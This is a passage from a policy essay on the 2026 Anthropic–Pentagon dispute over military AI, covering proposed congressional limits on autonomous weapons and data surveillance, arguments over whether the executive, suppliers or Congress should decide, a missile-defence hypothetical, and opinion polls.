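| May a weapon select and attack targets with nobody involved? | No | Yes, after review and testing, if its design allows for human judgment | No, apart from some non-lethal uses and missile interception |
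| May a supervised weapon do so? | Only full autonomy is refused | Yes, on the same conditions | Only for defence against objects |
| What happens when the models become more reliable? | Anthropic could lift the limit | There is no ban to lift | The ban stays until Congress changes it |
| May the Pentagon profile Americans in bulk from bought data? | No | Protections less specific than in rival bills | No, with exceptions |
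| May AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon? | Not separately mentioned | No | No, and it may not choose the targets |
| Who can remove the limit? | Anthropic, or both parties by amending the contract | Congress | Congress |

Taken literally, the Senate draft's requirement that operators be able to supervise a weapon and stop it would rule out a drone that has lost contact with them, which would be close to Anthropic's restriction. But if the committee kept Kelly's phrase "when appropriate given system design", the requirement would not apply to weapons meant to work alone. The committee's general enthusiasm for autonomous weapons makes this looser reading more likely.

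A statutory ban would also narrow what "any lawful use" means. The Pentagon could keep that term in all its contracts, and the term would exclude whatever Congress had made unlawful. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would not have to negotiate the limit or watch for breaches, and a less scrupulous supplier could not offer to drop it. But Gillibrand's limits bind only the Defense Department, so the FBI could still analyse bought data in ways forbidden to the NSA.

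Suppliers would gain little from the Senate committee's rules on weapons. The rules cover how the Pentagon designs, tests and supervises its systems. They don't give a company the right to set stricter limits, and they leave in place both of the powers that Hegseth used to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. The antitrust exemption that senators secured in the defence bill wouldn't oblige the Pentagon to accept a supplier's terms either. A company that refused a lawful use in 2027 would have about as little protection as Anthropic had in 2026.

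### Did the dispute influence Congress?

Going by the dates, Amodei's public refusal could have influenced the bills. They came about three months later, when every member of the defence committees would have known about it. But Congress writes an NDAA every year, and senators routinely introduce bills just before the committee meets so that it can adopt them. The refusal is therefore not needed to explain why several defence bills appeared in early June.

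Several of the ideas also predate the dispute. In 2023, Senator Ed Markey and three members of the House, one of them a Republican, proposed banning AI from deciding to launch nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over such decisions. Anthropic therefore had little or no influence on the Senate committee's clearest prohibition.

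The wording also offers little evidence of Anthropic's influence. The committee used the directive's phrase on human judgment and a sentence on ultimate human responsibility that matches Kelly's bill almost word for word. Its list of design requirements also follows Kelly's in nearly the same order. Gillibrand took her definition of an autonomous weapon from the directive. Amodei's phrase about taking people "out of the loop entirely" appears in none of these provisions.

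Other events explain much of Congress's interest in weapons. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, pointed out that the Pentagon had used AI heavily to plan strikes in the war with Iran. He read the proposals as a demand for "some kind of governance" over planning software as well as weapons. In July 2026, Field's *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* described a year of public disagreements between Congress and the Pentagon over that war and over the firing of senior officers, which some legislators saw as political. Legislators who distrust the Pentagon have reason to put its own rules into law, whatever its suppliers do.

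Sponsors and campaigners gave reasons of this kind. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, connected Kelly's provision with the spread of AI and autonomous weapons in the military. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) cited Vice President JD Vance's recent call to keep life-and-death decisions in human hands. These reasons may be incomplete, because someone moved by Anthropic's refusal would have had good reason not to mention it. The committees had Republican majorities, and quoting the vice president was a better way to persuade them than praising a company that his administration had just punished.

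The best evidence of influence is that Gillibrand's bill on the Pentagon's use of AI limits both autonomous weapons and the use of bought data. Before 2026, Congress had mostly dealt with autonomous weapons through reporting duties in the NDAA, and with bought data through a separate bill about brokers. Gillibrand's list of forbidden analysis also resembles Amodei's example of assembling scattered records into a picture of someone's life. A senator probably would not have paired these two uses that spring if Anthropic and the Pentagon had not just fought over them in public. Liang's article on the committee's draft also covers Hegseth's "any lawful use" instruction, so at least one specialist treated the contract dispute and the legislation as connected.

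Without the dispute, the defence committees would probably still have written something about autonomous weapons in 2026. They had added the duty to report waivers a year earlier, the military was using AI in a war, and the directive was about to change. Anthropic's refusal is most likely to have made a difference to the limits on domestic surveillance, because neither the war nor the directive's update raised that issue. Those are also the limits on which the Senate committee settled for the vaguer text.

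## Who should decide: the company, the executive or the legislature

By early December 2026 Congress had not settled whether the military may use AI for the two purposes that Anthropic refused, so Pentagon officials and their suppliers were deciding by contract. Commentators had argued since February about who should decide. Some thought the elected government alone should, some defended the supplier's right to refuse, and others wanted Congress to decide instead of the executive or the supplier.

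A supplier might have three powers, which people on every side tend to confuse. If it refuses to sell, the government loses nothing it already has. If it sells with conditions, the government gets the product in return for a promise, and the supplier can complain, sue or leave if officials break it. If it can disable a system already in use, it has power over a military operation in progress.

Anthropic couldn't disable Claude on the Pentagon's systems. Wiblin (2026), a podcast host who took the company's side, pointed out that its contract did not let it cut the military off suddenly. But Anthropic had built safeguards against the two uses into its models, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). If a model declines a task in the middle of an operation, the soldier using it is no better off than if the supplier had switched it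 off.

### Elected governments answer to voters

The case for letting the government decide starts with accountability. Leamer (2026), who runs the advocacy group Build American AI, wrote that the people responsible for using force answer to voters, while private contractors don't. But voters can punish only what they know about, and the Pentagon classifies much of what it does with AI. Voters also didn't elect Hegseth or Michael. A defender of the government can reply that both serve an elected president, that congressional committees can question them in closed session, and that voters can't remove Amodei. This reply works as a comparison, because the public has even less control over a company than over officials who act in secret.

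The argument also assumes that current law contains the limits that voters' representatives want. Michael relied on this assumption when he called Anthropic's restrictions undemocratic for going beyond what Congress had passed, as Breaking Defense reported in *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026). But Congress has passed almost nothing on bulk analysis of purchased data. Rozenshtein, in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules* (2026), agrees with Amodei that surveillance law lags behind AI and that "lawful" therefore covers more than it used to. Supporters of the government can reasonably answer that somebody has to decide while Congress is silent, and that an elected president has a better claim to do so than a company. But this answer defends the president's authority, while Michael had appealed to Congress's.

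The assumption is weaker where the executive writes its own rules. Michael cited the department's own regulations on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon can rewrite or waive Directive 3000.09, so a supplier that accepts "any lawful use" also accepts whatever later versions of the directive allow. Legislators would need to pass a statute to reverse a change, and the president could veto it.

Finally, on this argument, a supplier that sets a condition takes a policy decision away from the government. Palmer Luckey, the founder of Anduril, argued that even a ban on targeting innocent civilians requires someone to decide who is a civilian and what counts as targeting. As Wiblin summarises him, Anthropic's terms would have given the company a say in those decisions. Rozenshtein similarly said that nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the Pentagon an F-35 and then tell it which missions to fly.

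The Pentagon can turn down a condition it dislikes. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026) describes a company setting terms, and a customer choosing among companies, as ordinary procurement. Wiblin adds that a far-sighted defence secretary might welcome such limits because they could restrain a less scrupulous successor. One objection is that an agency can agree freely to a condition and later find that it has built too much around the product to leave. That risk is a good reason to read contracts carefully and keep a second supplier, but a weaker reason to deny that the agency consented.

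Luckey went further in remarks reported by Fortune (2026), saying that anyone who wants defence companies to be choosier than the law about their customers wants a "corporatocracy". His objection applies to refusing to sell as well as to selling with conditions, and it doesn't follow from the premises about voters. Civilian control of the army doesn't include control over who works for it, since a democracy with a volunteer army lets people decline to enlist.

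### The supplier's right to refuse

Defenders of the supplier start from the claim that nobody should have to help with what they think is wrong. Wiblin argued that forcing people to choose between such work and crushing retaliation is typical of China and North Korea. One objection is that a company has no conscience, only owners and staff who may disagree. Another is that the law requires some businesses, such as railways and power companies, to serve everyone. However, legislatures and courts created those duties along with rules on prices and service, and no statute imposes a similar general duty on AI developers.

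A writer in Small Wars Journal called Anthropic inconsistent because it had supported a war in which US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,700 targets in 72 hours, yet refused autonomous targeting and domestic spying. The writer described this as "risk management dressed as moral philosophy". But a right to refuse doesn't depend on having a complete moral theory, and Anthropic did not invent the distinction between people choosing targets and machines choosing them. Opinio Juris' *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* (2026) notes that the need for human involvement is one of the few principles widely shared in a decade of United Nations talks.

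A supplier may also know its product's faults better than the customer does. Amodei relied on this when he argued that current models lack the critical judgment of trained troops. The military can answer that it knows more about combat. According to the Internet Governance Project's *What Everyone Is Missing About Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026), autonomous systems in Ukraine engage targets at three to four times the usual rate with fewer human losses, sometimes without meaningful human oversight. We can't infer from those figures whether Claude could do the same job, since a general language model is a different product from software built to guide a drone. Still, knowing about a fault is a better reason to make the supplier warn the customer than to let it forbid the use, because a commander may sensibly use a flawed defence when there is no other. The supplier's knowledge of faults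 doesn't support Amodei's objection to surveillance, which would apply even if Claude worked perfectly.

The right to refuse is easiest to accept when the government can buy elsewhere. Rozenshtein thought this mostly resolves the two sides' claims, because Anthropic keeps its red lines, the Pentagon finds another vendor, and neither forces the other to give way. An indispensable supplier would upset that arrangement, because its conditions would work like a law that nobody had voted for. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) describes defence leaders realising how much they depended on Anthropic and that they risked losing access.

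Ben Thompson, who writes the technology blog Stratechery, concluded from this kind of dependence that Anthropic had to submit or expect the government to try to destroy it. He argued that if AI is as powerful as Amodei suggests when he compares it with nuclear weapons, no government will let a private company control it. Wiblin replied that Thompson had gone from predicting what powerful governments do to excusing it. He also doubted that fear of private control explained the Pentagon's behaviour, since a government with that fear would have regulated the whole industry and asked Congress for new powers. Wiblin is persuasive about the Pentagon's motives, but the general worry about private control remains, and a supplier's claim to set terms weakens as the supplier becomes harder to replace.

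A principle that protects Anthropic's red lines also has to apply to companies that Anthropic's supporters dislike. Rozenshtein asks what should happen if xAI refuses to support asylum processing or civil-rights enforcement under a new administration in 2029. He thinks the president should be able to drop xAI, which seems right. Someone who defended Anthropic's right to refuse in 2026 would have to grant xAI the same right, and could object only if xAI tried to keep the contract or stop the government from hiring a competitor. The right to refuse can therefore be applied consistently, but companies can't be relied on as guardians of the public, because how they use that right depends on who runs them.

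### The case for Congress

Castro (2026), in *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, asked whether the executive, private companies or Congress should set the limits, and Rozenshtein gave a detailed case for Congress. He objected that "bilateral haggling" between a defence secretary and a chief executive was producing the rules with no democratic input. Congress deliberately leaves many military details to the Pentagon because technology changes faster than statutes, but it already regulates weapons purchases, intelligence collection and contractors. Rozenshtein suggested that it specify which AI systems the military may buy and on what conditions, what suppliers must or must not build into them, and what the Pentagon must disclose. Congress could do this and still leave the engineering to the Pentagon.

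In January, Anthropic published the 79-page "constitution" on which it trains Claude. Abiri (2026) argued in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* that this told people what Anthropic had decided but gave them no authority over the decision. Anthropic also told TIME that models for the US military would not necessarily be trained on the same text. The military's models might therefore lack the constitution's instruction to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even though the military is the customer with the most power. Anthropic's statement also weakens the D.C. Circuit majority's use of the constitution as evidence of how Claude would behave for the military.

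Abiri wants public institutions to decide such principles, possibly with citizens helping to draft them. In a 2023 experiment, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project invited roughly 1,000 Americans to contribute principles for a model. Their list overlapped with the company's by about half, and the model trained on it showed less bias on nine social measures and did equally well on language and reasoning tasks. This suggests that public drafting is practical, but a sample chosen by a company has no more authority to bind a government than the company has.

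Legislation also outlasts a change of president or supplier. The case for it is hardest to make for secret programmes. In *Tech-authoritarian gaslighting*, exasperatedalien cites the Reagan administration's secret arms sales to Iran and the CIA's drug experiments on unwitting people as reasons to distrust any promise of lawful use. A closer precedent is the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records, which a secret court approved from 2006 under a broad reading of a 2001 statute. Congress ended it in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden leaked it. So a statute can fail for years while the public doesn't know how officials interpret it. But once the programme became public, judges could apply the statute and legislators could amend it. Suppliers are no better placed to police secret work. Anthropic, for example, could not see the Pentagon's prompts.

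Congress is also slow. The yearly defence bill gives it a regular chance to act on military AI, but months after the dispute the bill's limits on surveillance were still vague or missing. Rozenshtein says Congress should hurry, which doesn't tell anyone what to do in the meantime. Until a law passes, the executive or the supplier decides by default. There is a case for deferring to the more cautious of the two when the harm is hard to undo, as with a secret file on every citizen, since Congress can later override a company's limit by law. The case for caution is less clear with weapons, because soldiers may die while legislators debate.

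### An objection during a missile attack

The argument about weapons intensified in early December 2025, when Michael asked Amodei whether Anthropic would let Claude help stop a hypothetical hypersonic missile attack on the United States. Albergotti (2026) relays two accounts of the answer in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*. People familiar with the administration said Amodei told the Pentagon to check with Anthropic during the attack. Anthropic called this "patently false" and said that every draft it proposed had allowed missile defence. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a similar account from a defence official, who described an intercontinental missile and placed the meeting in January.

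Michael had in mind Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile shield, which would include interceptors in orbit. He told Pirate Wires that the interceptors would have 90 seconds to find and hit a missile. AI might have to tell a warhead from a decoy and choose the weapon. The Republic quotes him as wanting "a reliable, steady partner" for autonomous systems.

Suppose a company's model runs inside such a shield and the company objects while missiles are in flight. It might object on principle, because the shield fires without a person's approval. Or it might object because its engineers have just discovered that the model mistakes some airliners for missiles.

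| Who should decide | Before the sale | During the attack | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The executive | It sets the terms; the company accepts them or loses the contract | The commander decides, after hearing any warning | Officials answer to the president, Congress and voters |
| The supplier, for its own part in the work | It may refuse, or ask for conditions | It must report the fault, but should not shut down a defence people rely on | It may decline to renew or update the model |
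| Congress | A statute says whether the shield may fire unsupervised | The commander follows the statute; the company reports faults | Investigators check the records and Congress can change the rule |

None of the three positions, sensibly read, lets the company switch the shield off during the attack. A right not to take part lets the company refuse further work, but by then its model is already installed, and disabling it would be a new act that could kill people who never agreed to the experiment. Similarly, a surgeon may decline an operation but can't walk out halfway through. The discovery about airliners matters more than the objection on principle because it gives the commander new information, though the commander must still weigh it against the missiles.

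The hypothetical is therefore a strong argument against remote switches but a poor one against Anthropic, which had no switch and said it would allow missile defence. It does show a drawback of selling with conditions. A Pentagon official told Albergotti, "You can't lead tactical ops by exception", and a soldier with 90 seconds to respond can't study a contract. But laws need exceptions too, and those in Gillibrand's bill don't clearly allow a missile defence system to protect a city without human supervision. Whoever sets the limits has to foresee such emergencies, though a legislature would at least have to do so in public.

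### Replaceable suppliers and government-controlled models

Governments can also reduce the problem by making sure no supplier is indispensable. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) proposes limiting commercial models to analysing information. State-owned software would send each task to one or more models, put their answers into a common format and check them against the state's rules. It would also record which model version produced each answer and switch to another model if one became unavailable. Wei and Shu suggest testing whether the mission could continue if a supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification.

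The paper reports no experiment, so it doesn't show how much performance a military would lose by switching models. State-owned software can send a refused task elsewhere, but it can't make a model do what its training leads it to decline. Wei and Shu also would not let a model's output trigger force without approval from a designated person or institution, which is awkward for the Pentagon because it is close to Anthropic's restriction on weapons. A shield with 90 seconds to act could comply only if someone had approved the interception in advance.

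Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, prefers open-weight models, which a government can download and run itself. No supplier can withdraw a copy the government already holds. Grogan claims that open models have caught up with the best closed ones. If that were true for military work, the Pentagon would have had an easier way to replace Claude. Many of the leading open models also come from China, as Grogan acknowledges, which makes them an awkward basis for American weapons.

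Either approach would weaken the objection that one company could dictate military policy, but it would also remove a check, because an army that runs its own copy of a model has no supplier to object to how the army uses it. Limits would then have to come from the army's own rules or from the law.

### What the polls asked

Some supporters of Anthropic answered the charge of being undemocratic with opinion polls. Wiblin cited a poll by The Economist/YouGov (2026) in which Americans favoured company limits by nearly two to one, and asked whether it was democratic to deny people what they want. Three other polls on the question appeared within weeks: ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) and Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026).

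| Poll, date in 2026 and sample | Choices | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ITIF, 25 February, 1,976 adults | Companies may restrict uses such as domestic surveillance; companies must give the military full access | 53%; 29% |
| The Economist/YouGov, 6–9 March, 1,563 adult citizens | Companies may restrict military use; the military may use AI "any way it wants" | 44%; 25%; 32% not sure |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation, 6–8 March, 2,200 adults | If a company refuses the two uses, the government should negotiate limits; require the uses; ban the company from US business | 41%; 12%; 16%; 31% not sure |
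| Change Research, 8–12 March, 1,541 registered voters | The company decides; the two sides compromise; the military may use any important US technology | 42%; 23%; 17% |

The poll's wording probably helped the companies. The Pentagon had asked for any lawful use, which is narrower than using AI "any way it wants". Americans for Responsible Innovation did not offer the most ordinary response as a choice: ending the contract and buying from someone else. None of the listed choices mentions Congress, although Change Research found that people who chose "something else" often asked for congressional oversight.

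Opinion also split by party. YouGov's *Many Americans think AI companies should be able to limit how US* (2026) reports that Democrats favoured company limits by 64% to 10%, while Republicans preferred military freedom by 47% to 24%. Many people had no settled view, and 56% of respondents in ITIF's poll had heard little or nothing about the dispute.

People were surer about the uses themselves. In ITIF's poll, 79% wanted a human to make the final decision before any lethal force. The title of Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Three Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* slightly overstates its results, since 75% wanted human judgment over lethal force but only 57% supported limits on government surveillance with AI. In a March phone survey of 1,397 randomly selected adults for the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*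 (2026), 51% opposed using AI to select military targets and 36% supported it. Respondents split 45% to 44% in favour of military surveillance "for security purposes", though the question did not include the word "domestic".

Public support for AI weapons also depends on what other countries are doing. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) describes a Gallup survey of 3,128 adults in which support for developing AI weapons rose from 39% to 53% if another country was building them.

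People can support company limits without trusting the companies. In September 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and that 86% wanted to require developers to meet independent safety standards. The question about standards concerned safety in general, so it doesn't show who respondents think should limit the military. But the poll makes it hard to read the spring polls as support for letting chief executives decide.
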